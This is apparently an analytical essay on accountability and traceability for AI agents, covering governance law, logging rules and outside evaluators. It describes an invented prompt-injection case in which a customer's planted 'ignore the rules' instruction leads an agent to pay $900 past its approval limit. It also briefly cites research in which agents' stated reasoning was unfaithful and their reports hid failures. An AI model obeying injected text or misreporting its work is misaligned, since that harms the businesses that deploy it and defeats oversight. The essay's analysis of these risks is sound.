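# Traceability and Accountability in AI Governance, and Why Machine-Led Decisions Strain Them

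## AI agents and the argument that they strain accountability

Companies and regulators rely on accountability and traceability when a decision goes wrong. Accountability means that someone has to explain and justify the decision to a person or body that can question them and impose consequences. Traceability means that an investigator can connect the outcome to the actions, data and people that produced it. Both principles are older than AI, and firms apply them every day to loans, expense claims and refunds.

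AI agents are systems that use a language model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment. They act quickly, often without a person watching, and a single task may involve software from several firms. A number of researchers think this makes traceability and accountability harder to apply. Some of them also expect that nobody will be able to answer for certain decisions.

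### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text, by reading a passage, called the context, and drawing a continuation from a probability distribution over what could come next. A programmer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools. A tool call is the agent's request to outside software, such as a payment system or a database. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model writes the name of an action and the details it needs, such as an order number. An ordinary program then carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A common short definition is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

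Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sets out the loop in its documentation for developers:

1. The model receives the request, along with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. The surrounding software runs the tools and feeds the results back.
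4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model gives a reply that contains no tool call.
5. The software returns that last reply, with a tally of usage and cost.

In Anthropic's example, a developer asks Claude to fix failing tests in a program. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The developer didn't specify those steps. The word "agent" now mostly refers to systems like this, in which the model chooses the actions and their order. If a programmer sets the sequence in advance, the system is a workflow, even if a language model does some of the work inside it.

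The model picks the tool, but the people who set up the agent control whether the call runs. They can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. When the software refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

A model can also hold only a limited amount of context. When a long session nears the limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. The text an agent is working from when it takes its fortieth action can therefore differ from what a person would see by reading the conversation from the start.

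*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) puts the loop in two lines of mathematics:

*aₜ* ~ π(*a* | *sₜ*)

*sₜ₊₁* = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ₊₁*)

The state *sₜ* is all the information the agent has at step *t*: the goal, the accumulated context and anything it has retrieved from memory. The policy π gives the probability of each possible next action in that state, and the sign ~ means that the agent draws one action according to those probabilities. The observation *oₜ₊₁* is the result of that action, and *f* combines the old state, the action and the result into the next state. Suppose the policy gives a 90% chance to asking a manager and a 10% chance to paying a refund in some state. Two runs from that state can then end differently even if nothing malfunctions. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one task, including the results it received.

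### Providers and deployers

Several organisations are usually involved with one agent, and the law gives them different names. The two most important, "provider" and "deployer", come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

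A firm can be both provider and deployer, as when a shop builds its own support agent and runs it under its own name. The Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a system around an AI model, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract. Agents are often built on another company's model. One company trains the language model, another builds it into a product with tools and instructions, and a third offers the product to customers.

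### A refund of $900

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the example of a customer-support agent that issues a refund it should not have issued. The following invented case builds on it. A retailer deploys a support agent that it bought from a software company. The software company is the agent's provider, and it built the agent on a language model from a third firm. One afternoon the agent does the following:

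1. It reads a message from a customer about an order. Among the complaints is a planted instruction to ignore the rules and refund the order in full.
2. It looks up the order in the retailer's database and finds a purchase of $900.
3. It requests a fraud score from another company's system and receives a number.
4. It decides on a refund of $900, although the retailer's policy requires human approval for anything above $200.
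5. It calls the payment tool, and the money leaves the retailer's account.
6. It writes the customer a polite confirmation.

No employee saw any of this before the payment went out. The $200 limit was a sentence in the system prompt, and the payment tool accepted any amount. Security engineers call the customer's trick a prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the retailer's rule and the customer's sentence as text in the same context and may follow the wrong one. In a fixed workflow, code would have sent any refund over $200 to a manager's queue, whatever the customer had written.

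Although the case is invented, the product it describes is ordinary. In November 2025 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced that agents on its customer-service platform could look up orders and process refunds without human intervention (*Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support*, 2025). A year later the company extended the platform. According to Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026), its agents can now verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived, generate a return address and issue the refund. They hand over to a person only when the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the matter calls for human judgment. The retailer in the case wanted the same arrangement but failed to enforce it.

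Suppose a clerk at the same retailer had paid the $900 refund. The clerk fills in a form with the order number, the amount and the reason for the refund, and signs it. Because the amount is above $200, a manager countersigns. If an auditor checks the refund six months later, the form shows what happened, who did it and who had the authority to allow it. If the reason seems inadequate, the auditor can ask the people who signed. A clerk who paid because a customer's letter said to ignore the rules would have to explain that decision, as would a manager who signed without reading the form.

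The agent's refund also leaves a payment record, a message thread and perhaps a log of tool calls. But there is no signature, because nobody approved the payment. The fraud score came from a system that the retailer does not run. The payment record shows the amount and the time, but not whether the agent paid because of the planted sentence, the fraud score or something else in the context.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares agents with the power of attorney, the legal document by which one person lets another act for them. A power of attorney is in writing, names a person, sets limits and can be revoked. According to the paper, control handed to an agent today has none of these features. That is too strong as a general description, since Anthropic's tools, for instance, let a developer restrict what an agent may do and cap what it may spend. It is more accurate for agents that no one in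 particular owns. An agent can run on a schedule and keep acting after the employee who set it up has moved to another job. In a 2026 survey that *Who Can Say No?* cites, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in their systems, and only about a fifth had a set procedure for shutting old agents down. A vendor of control tools commissioned that survey, so the figures are rough at best.

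### The argument in five premises

The worry about agents appears in many versions, and most of them run together claims about evidence, speed and blame. Separated out, the argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Holding someone to account for a decision requires a true account of what was done and why.
2. When a machine made the decision, that account has to come from records.
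3. The records that agents leave are incomplete, investigators cannot simply rerun the decision to fill the gaps, and the records do not show the agent's reasons.
4. Records and approvals help only if someone can review them properly and in time, and agents act faster than reviewers can keep up.
5. So a growing share of decisions has nobody who can properly be held to account for them.

The first premise concerns what accountability is, and it would apply equally to the clerk. A manager who disciplines an employee for a refund without finding out what happened has punished the employee but not held them to account in the sense intended here. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that such an account must answer three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They conclude that no agent system can be accountable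 unless it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to answer all three.

Premise 2 rests on a difference between the agent and the clerk. The clerk roughly remembers the afternoon, and an auditor can compare that memory with the form. The retailer can question the agent too, but the model works from whatever text is in its context. When a developer resumes an old session in Anthropic's software, the software restores the session's stored history and the model continues from there. So asking the agent what it did is mostly another way of consulting the record. Outsiders depend on the record even more. *Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what an agent did, proving it to third parties, and checking that the actions stayed within authorised bounds. A log that satisfies the retailer's own engineers may prove nothing to third parties if those engineers could have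 edited it.

Premise 3 combines three separate complaints. One is that records are incomplete. Nian and colleagues report that existing tools often omit or poorly represent errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. If the refund's record lacked an approval entry, an auditor could not tell whether no manager approved the payment or the software failed to record the approval. Another complaint is that rerunning the agent may not reproduce what it did. The agent's loop drew the action from a probability distribution, so a second run may not produce the refund.

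The last complaint is that the reasons for an agent's actions are hard to establish. In the refund case, the visible event is the payment call, but Shah points out that this call only carries out a decision made at an earlier step. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but auditors may not be able to rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures.

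Premise 4 concerns the people who have to read the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that a retailer could solve the problems described so far by keeping better logs and having a manager approve every large payment. An overseer has to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the details it passes to them and its changes of plan, and the agent generates all of this faster than a person can meaningfully review it. The manager's countersignature on the clerk's form was useful because the manager had time to read the form. People who must approve one step after another also tend to stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue.

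Premise 5 depends heavily on the word "properly". After a bad refund, the retailer can nearly always find somebody to blame, if only the employee who last touched the settings, but the premise is that for a growing share of decisions nobody can fairly be blamed. The retailer can point to the software company, which can point to the developer of the language model or to the firm behind the fraud score, and all of them can point to the customer. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this can end: accountability spreads over so many actors that none of them has to answer, or it falls on an actor that cannot bear it, such as the AI system itself. They defend a stronger thesis than premise 5, that under some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions no amount of effort can achieve accountability until the arrangement changes. Premise 5 is only that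 decisions for which nobody can fairly be blamed are a growing share of the total. This growth is supposed to come from agents spreading into work that people used to do. Wheatley writes that before the November 2026 update to Amazon's platform, an agent facing a product return had to call on a human.

Better engineering could weaken premises 3 and 4, since both describe how agents and their overseers currently work. Premise 5 follows from the first four only if we also assume that people and companies can't properly be held accountable for decisions they could neither have known about nor stopped. Many people reject that assumption for companies. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators argue that an agent's deployer should be responsible, not the model's vendor, while practitioners reply that deployers can struggle to oversee every agent and every decision. On the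 regulators' view, the retailer is responsible for the $900 payment even if none of its managers could have caught it in time.

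## What accountability and traceability mean

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution, including low costs and courteous staff. Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, so he needed a definition narrow enough that an institution could fail to meet it. "Traceability" is a less political word, but security engineers and AI governance researchers use it to mean different things. Whether the first two premises of the argument about agents are true depends partly on which meanings the reader has in mind.

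### Accountability

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body owed the account. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The obligation can come from law or custom, or the actor can take it on voluntarily, as in a voluntary audit.

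The clerk who paid a $900 refund would normally start by telling the auditor what happened and why. The auditor then asks whether the reason on the form was good enough, and perhaps whether the customer's letter looked genuine. Finally, the auditor judges the payment, and the clerk may get a warning or hear that it was fine. The clerk gives this account after the fact. A manager's approval before the refund is paid is a control on the payment, and the manager becomes accountable for that approval when someone can later ask about it.

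Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that sanctions have to be possible, even if nobody ever imposes one, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still get people redress. Consequences include fines, dismissals, a veto on the actor's decision, and the bad publicity of having to explain oneself on television. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, many national audit offices can expose waste but cannot make a ministry stop it, so they leave that to parliament.

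On this definition, "the retailer is accountable for the refund" is incomplete. The retailer's board may want an account from the manager who launched the agent, the retailer may want one from the software company, and a regulator may want one from the retailer. Each relationship has its own actor and forum and concerns different conduct. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, lists the questions to ask: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. The AI agent is a poor candidate for the actor because, although it can write a justification on request, it owns no money that a court could take and holds no post that it could lose.

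### Responsibility, liability and transparency

According to Bovens, French, German, Dutch, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not distinguish it from responsibility. English speakers often confuse the two as well. Responsibility concerns who brought about a harm or had a duty to prevent it, and it doesn't need a forum. A clerk who notices an old mistake that nobody else will ever find is responsible for it but has no one to answer to. Conversely, a manager may have to explain a loss to the board and then turn out not to be responsible for it.

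Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or accept a penalty. A lawsuit can involve both liability and accountability, since the defendant has to give reasons in court and may then have to pay damages. But many disputes end in a settlement, which a company can reach without giving reasons.

Transparency means that information is available. Bovens regards it as an important precondition of accountability but not a form of it, because making information available does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any particular forum. If the retailer put every refund record on its website, it would be very transparent, but it would be accountable only if someone could read the records, question the retailer and act on the answers. Williams and colleagues conclude from this that transparency, interpretability and similar concepts, which are common in AI policy documents, have little effect unless someone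 can call a company to account for failing to provide them.

### Traceability, broad and narrow

The term "traceability" comes from logistics, where it refers to tracking goods and the operations performed on them during production. Software engineers adapted it to mean the links between, for example, a requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll defines the concept much more broadly in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). For Kroll, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in enough detail to explain why it behaves as it does. In the refund case, an investigator would need not only the agent's trajectory but also the system prompt with its $200 limit and a record of who decided to put the limit there and not in the payment tool. The results of any tests before launch would matter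 too, and so would the reason for deploying the agent. If the retailer wanted to cut waiting times, for example, that might explain why nobody insisted on a manager's approval.

Security engineers work with a narrower definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats accountability and traceability as a single design principle, SA-8(22), in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). As myctrl.tools reproduces it in *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*, the principle is that it should be possible to trace security-relevant actions "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". The system therefore has to identify that entity uniquely, record the sequence of actions, and protect the record from unauthorised access and changes, so that nobody can later deny an action by altering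 the record.

The words "on whose behalf" suit AI agents well because they refer to the person or company the software works for. But they can be ambiguous. The agent paid the $900 with the retailer's credentials, at a customer's request, so a log might list either of them as the party it acted for. If the retailer ran ten agents on one shared account, it might not even be possible to tell from the log which agent had paid. According to NIST's guidance, giving each user or program only the access it needs makes it easier to attribute actions to particular entities.

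If the retailer gets all of this right, a tamper-proof record shows that the refund agent, acting for the retailer, paid $900 at a certain time. That would satisfy SA-8(22), but the record might not include the reason the limit was only a sentence in a prompt, which Kroll's definition covers and NIST's does not. NIST's narrower definition is still useful, because a company that cannot tell which of its systems made a payment will struggle to explain it.

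### Logs, monitoring and explanations

Traceability depends on whether an investigator can connect logged events to everything else that matters. One weak point is the record of which version of the system was running. An agent's behaviour depends on the model version, the instructions, the tool definitions and several other settings. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or to run models and agents. It found no platform whose default records included a digital fingerprint of all these settings together, meaning a code computed from the contents that changes whenever they change. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 offered version numbers by default, but behind labels that can later be reassigned to a different version. A log entry that names "the current refund agent" may therefore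 not establish which system prompt the agent had at the time. The survey covers documentation and default settings, so a careful company could be recording more.

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, usually so that a person or another program can step in. A monitor could have blocked the $900 payment without recording that it did so. Traceability helps afterwards, so it would not have stopped the payment.

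An explanation is a statement of why something happened, and it can be wrong. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, warns that explanations of software can turn into "just-so" stories that make a mistaken idea look credible. If the agent wrote that it paid because the customer was upset, the retailer would need the trajectory and the design records to decide whether to believe that explanation.

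### Cases that test the definitions

In the first test, the software company credits the retailer $900 and declines to discuss the matter. The retailer has its money back, and if the contract required the payment, the software company has met its liability. But the company has explained nothing, and the retailer cannot question it. Bovens's definition therefore doesn't count this as accountability, which seems right because the retailer still doesn't know whether the same message would work again.

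The case is harder when the log is complete but no outsider may read it. Suppose the software company records every step the agent takes but treats the log as a trade secret. Its engineers can trace the decision, but the retailer, the customer and the regulator cannot. Whether a decision is traceable depends on who is trying to trace it, so a company's claim that its agent's decisions are "fully traceable" means little unless the company also says who can read the log. The log could still support accountability inside the software company, for instance if managers used it to question the engineers.

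Many companies appoint a named owner for each AI system, and the retailer could do the same. Suppose its "AI owner" is a middle manager who cannot edit the system prompt, change the payment limit or switch the agent off. After the bad refund, the board questions this manager and withholds a bonus. This resembles accountability because it has an actor, a forum and a consequence, but Bovens's actor has to explain *their own* conduct, and the manager did not choose the arrangement that let the payment through. The manager can account for whether they warned anyone. Somebody else decided to launch an agent with an unlimited payment tool, and the board has not yet questioned that person.

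The most difficult real example comes from Anthropic, an AI company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, METR would look at the information and publish its conclusions.

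A Ukrainian news report, Syzov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks.

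METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say where they rested on redacted material. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader scope than the narrow categories it had described in October.

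OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed with a pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team's access is limited, and it has the right to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. A month earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that both companies sought significant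 control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

None of these evaluators can fine a company or stop it from releasing a model, but they could still be forums in Bovens's sense, since he accepts audit offices that only investigate and publish. The arrangement is voluntary, but this does not disqualify them either, because he also accepts obligations that actors impose on themselves. The evaluators can ask questions and pass judgement, and a bad verdict could damage a company's reputation.

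When a national audit office finds waste, parliament can use the report to put pressure on a minister, but an evaluator's findings may lead to nothing unless a regulator, a customer or the public decides to act. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, so Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

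Anthropic can fairly be called accountable to METR, in a weak and revocable form. Calling it publicly accountable is a stronger claim, because the public cannot question the company and sees the verdict without most of the evidence. People can accept an accountant's opinion without reading the ledgers because accountants work to settled standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no agreed methods for measuring it, and companies do not make structured claims that an evaluator could cleanly verify or refute. An outside reader who gets only the evaluator's conclusion therefore has little to check it against.

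### Does accountability need a true account?

According to premise 1, accountability for a decision requires a true account of it. Bovens's definition requires only an obligation to explain and a forum that can question the explanation, which may turn out to be false. A clerk who lies to the auditor is still accountable, because the auditor can punish the lie. A clerk who has lost the form can face a warning for losing it.

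In either situation, the auditor cannot judge the refund on its merits. If nobody knows whether the clerk was tricked or took a share of the money, any verdict on the payment is a guess. Premise 1 is therefore right about individual decisions. It is wrong if it means that a forum can do nothing whenever an account is missing, because the forum can always ask why it is missing.

Kroll's 2018 paper makes a version of this point about computers. People built each system for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use for that purpose. They must have had reasons, and a forum can demand them. Kroll therefore calls it a category error to describe algorithms as black boxes whose decisions nobody can understand, as critics and some engineers had done. In his view, people outside the company usually find a system opaque because the people in control have chosen not to build, test or document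 it in a way that would let others understand it. He points out that aircraft systems are also very complex, yet their makers give robust safety guarantees. He calls it "malpractice" for a company to deploy a system that it cannot understand well enough.

Kroll also distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. Investigators can study its design, including its goals, requirements and mechanisms, or they can study its behaviour by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Neither requires a step-by-step account of a particular decision. In his example of online advertising, it may be hard to say why a given person saw a given advert, but the company knows what the system is for and measures whether it works.

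This argument is strong in the refund case. The retailer may never learn why the agent followed the planted sentence, but it can find out why the payment tool accepted any amount, because a person configured the tool. The board can ask that person to explain the decision and judge the explanation.

Kroll's approach, however, asks companies to justify deploying a system rather than to explain its individual decisions, and some people want the individual explanation. A customer whose refund the agent refused wants to know why it refused *her*, and a good answer about testing procedures will not satisfy her. Kroll accepts this. He argues that a right to individual explanations does not remedy opacity and diverts attention from effects on whole groups. His examples, advertising and credit scoring, also have fairly definite jobs. A company can test whether a credit model predicts defaults, but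 it is harder to say what would show that an agent is adequate for "customer support", when customers can write anything to it and it can respond with a long series of actions. Kroll could reply that a company should not launch an agent if it cannot say what adequate means, and that reply is hard to reject when the agent has access to the company's bank account.

Premise 2, that the account of a machine's decision has to come from records, can be divided in a similar way. It holds for what the agent did, but much less for why the retailer let it do so. The facts of that afternoon, such as the customer's exact message and the fraud score that came back, can only come from records. But the people who chose the agent's design can explain their reasons, and an auditor can compare their memories with the design documents, just as an auditor could compare the clerk's memory with the form. An engineer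 could also send the planted sentence to a copy of the agent many times and count how often it pays, which would reveal a weakness even if the original log were lost.

### Is traceability necessary, and is it enough?

Some definitions of accountability include traceability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes accountability as requiring identifiable actors, ways of questioning them and possible consequences, all supported by records that make actions and justifications traceable. Under such a definition, accountability needs traceable records, so it is more useful to ask whether a society could get the benefits of accountability without them.

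The best candidate is strict liability, a legal rule that makes someone pay for a harm whether or not they were at fault. A legislature could make every retailer pay for losses that its agents cause to customers. A court would not have to ask why the agent acted as it did, and retailers would have a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Someone who cares mainly about compensation and fewer errors might be satisfied with that, even though Bovens would not call it accountability.

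Kroll objects when some scholars treat the harms of computer systems like pollution, as side effects that nobody could have foreseen, because he thinks this excuses the failures before they happen. He would rather judge companies as the law judges doctors, who cannot foresee every outcome but still have to meet a standard of care. This is a good objection to leniency, but it doesn't apply to strict liability, which makes the company pay whether or not it could have foreseen the harm.

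Strict liability has a different weakness because it still requires some tracing. A customer who lost money has to show that this retailer's agent caused the loss, rather than the bank or a fraudster with a copied website. That is close to the narrow traceability of SA-8(22). Some harms would also stay hidden without fuller records. If the agent refused refunds more often to customers with foreign names, each customer would see only their own refusal, and only a comparison across many cases would reveal the pattern. Imposing consequences therefore requires some traceability, though not the broad kind that Kroll describes. Judging whether a particular decision was justified requires considerably more.

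Traceability is not sufficient for accountability, as the secret log shows. Even a perfect record is no use to a forum that cannot read it, and it changes nothing if no forum exists. A record also does not include a judgment of whether the action was justified. Azarang separates traceability, which concerns how things relate to each other, from justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time supported going ahead. Only a check of justifiability can end in a refusal. Azarang is writing about the release of new software versions, but the distinction also applies to the refund. A complete trace would show a $900 payment, a $200 limit and no approval, but a person or a piece of software would still have to compare the three and flag the violation.

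## What company governance and the law require

Most companies already have someone check payments against limits and approvals. An accountant samples the refunds, an internal auditor checks the accountant's work, and a board committee hears about anything serious. Laws back much of this work by making particular people accountable and requiring them to keep or sign records that someone else can check. Legislatures and courts made the older rules with human employees and predictable software in mind. The newer rules on AI cover logs in more detail but so far apply to fewer companies.

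### Directors and the duty to stay informed

Delaware is the legal home of most large American public companies, so its courts largely decide what American directors owe their shareholders. In 1996 the state's Court of Chancery considered a claim against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but its opinion set out what is now called the Caremark duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting serious problems to them.

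The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In both cases shareholders have to show bad faith, not just honest incompetence, and most of these lawsuits fail.

The Delaware Supreme Court let one such case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), go ahead. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated products from the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Shareholders of a Delaware company can inspect its books for a proper purpose, and much of the evidence came from Blue Bell's own papers, including minutes that showed no regular board discussion of food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior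 officers have a similar duty within their own areas.

The directors of the retailer with the refund agent would easily meet this standard, because nobody could show bad faith over one $900 payment. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business losses, as opposed to breaches of the law, and money lost to a trickster looks like a business loss. The directors would face a greater risk of liability if they did nothing after hearing that the agent was unlawfully refusing refunds to thousands of customers.

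The duty rests on the assumption that some person in the company will know about a problem. At Blue Bell, people inside the company knew about the listeria, but the information did not reach the board. When an agent pays refunds all night, there may be no employee who knows about a problem with them. The retailer can have software flag every refund above the limit and have a manager report the totals, but someone has to set that up, because even a complete log would not keep the directors informed if nobody read it.

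### Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify each annual and quarterly report, including statements about the controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

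The Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of "internal control over financial reporting" covers the refunds that customer support issues. A company needs records that accurately reflect its transactions in reasonable detail, and reasonable assurance that it spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. The retailer's management had authorised refunds above $200 only with human approval, so it had not authorised the agent's payment, regardless of what the customer had written.

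Under American auditing standards, the seriousness of a weak control depends on the error it could let through as well as the error that happened. A single $900 error would make no difference to a large retailer's accounts, but a payment tool that accepts any amount could let through much larger ones. If there is a reasonable possibility that the company would miss a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, management has to disclose a "material weakness". Whether the retailer has one would depend on its other controls, such as a daily comparison of refunds with orders.

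Auditors test a manual control, such as the manager's countersignature, by checking a sample of transactions for the signature. A fully automated control needs much less testing, because a program that blocks refunds above $200 today will block them tomorrow if nobody has changed it. Neither method works well for the sentence in the agent's system prompt that sets the limit. It leaves no signature, and the model may obey it in 25 test cases and disobey it in the next, when a customer writes something cleverer. If the retailer moved the limit into the payment tool, an auditor could treat it as an ordinary automated control, and it would matter much less that the model chooses its actions probabilistically.

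### Named managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers, who could say that a failure had happened below them or that a committee had made the decision. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later extended to most financial firms, addresses this by setting out in advance who is responsible for what. The regulators approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. Larger firms also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together.

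If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that area. It can penalise that manager if it proves they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. A supplier was carrying out the work, and the regulator found that the officer had not done enough to obtain assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who buys an agent from a software company would be in a similar position.

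The regime addresses the problem of the powerless "AI owner", the middle manager whom a board blames for an agent that the manager cannot change or switch off. A senior manager is supposed to have real authority over the area in their statement, and the regulator asks what a person with that authority should have done. But the regime depends on reasonable steps existing and on people in the industry broadly knowing what they are. There are decades of practice to compare a bank's lending policy against, and much less for an agent that has been running for eight months.

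The Delaware duty, Sarbanes-Oxley and the Senior Managers Regime all let a forum question people who never knew about the particular decision. Directors answer for the reporting system, financial officers for the controls and senior managers for their area. This is a problem for premise 5 of the argument about agents, which is that people can't fairly answer for what they neither knew about nor could have stopped. The test under these rules is whether they should have arranged things so that somebody would know. A weaker form of the premise still applies when a court or regulator decides what was reasonable, because a manager can hardly be at fault for failing to do something that no company knows how to do.

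### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The rules described so far let companies decide which records their software should produce. The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are regulated products covered through Annex I, or safety components of such products. The others have uses listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives examples in the courts, policing, migration, schooling, employment and essential services.

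Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the records: spotting when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider must work out which events are relevant to those purposes.

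A system for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, must log at least when each use started and ended, the database it searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that no other use in Annex III has required minimum log contents. A bank's credit-scoring agent could therefore keep a log that serves all three purposes without showing which tool call or model step decided an application.

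Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The period can be longer, since the text of Article 26(6) reproduced by SpringLex, a website that mirrors EU legislation, requires one "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the system was designed, for ten years. Mahale notes that the description of the system can therefore be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. A customer who complains after seven months might find that the company still has the design documents but has lawfully deleted the log.

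Both retention duties also cover only logs under the company's control. In an arrangement like the retailer's, the software company might hold the agent's steps, the model developer the text going in and out of the model, and the retailer only the payments. Even if each company kept all its records, none would have the full trajectory.

Keeping a log also does not ensure that anyone can use it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log that does not show how events relate to each other may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support human oversight, which Article 14 requires separately. For example, a list of tool calls with times would show that the refund agent received a fraud score before it paid, but not whether the payment depended on the score.

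None of these record-keeping duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic event logs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
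| Article 19 | Providers keep the logs | The same two dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep the logs | The same two dates |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions on request | 2 August 2026 |

### The draft logging standards

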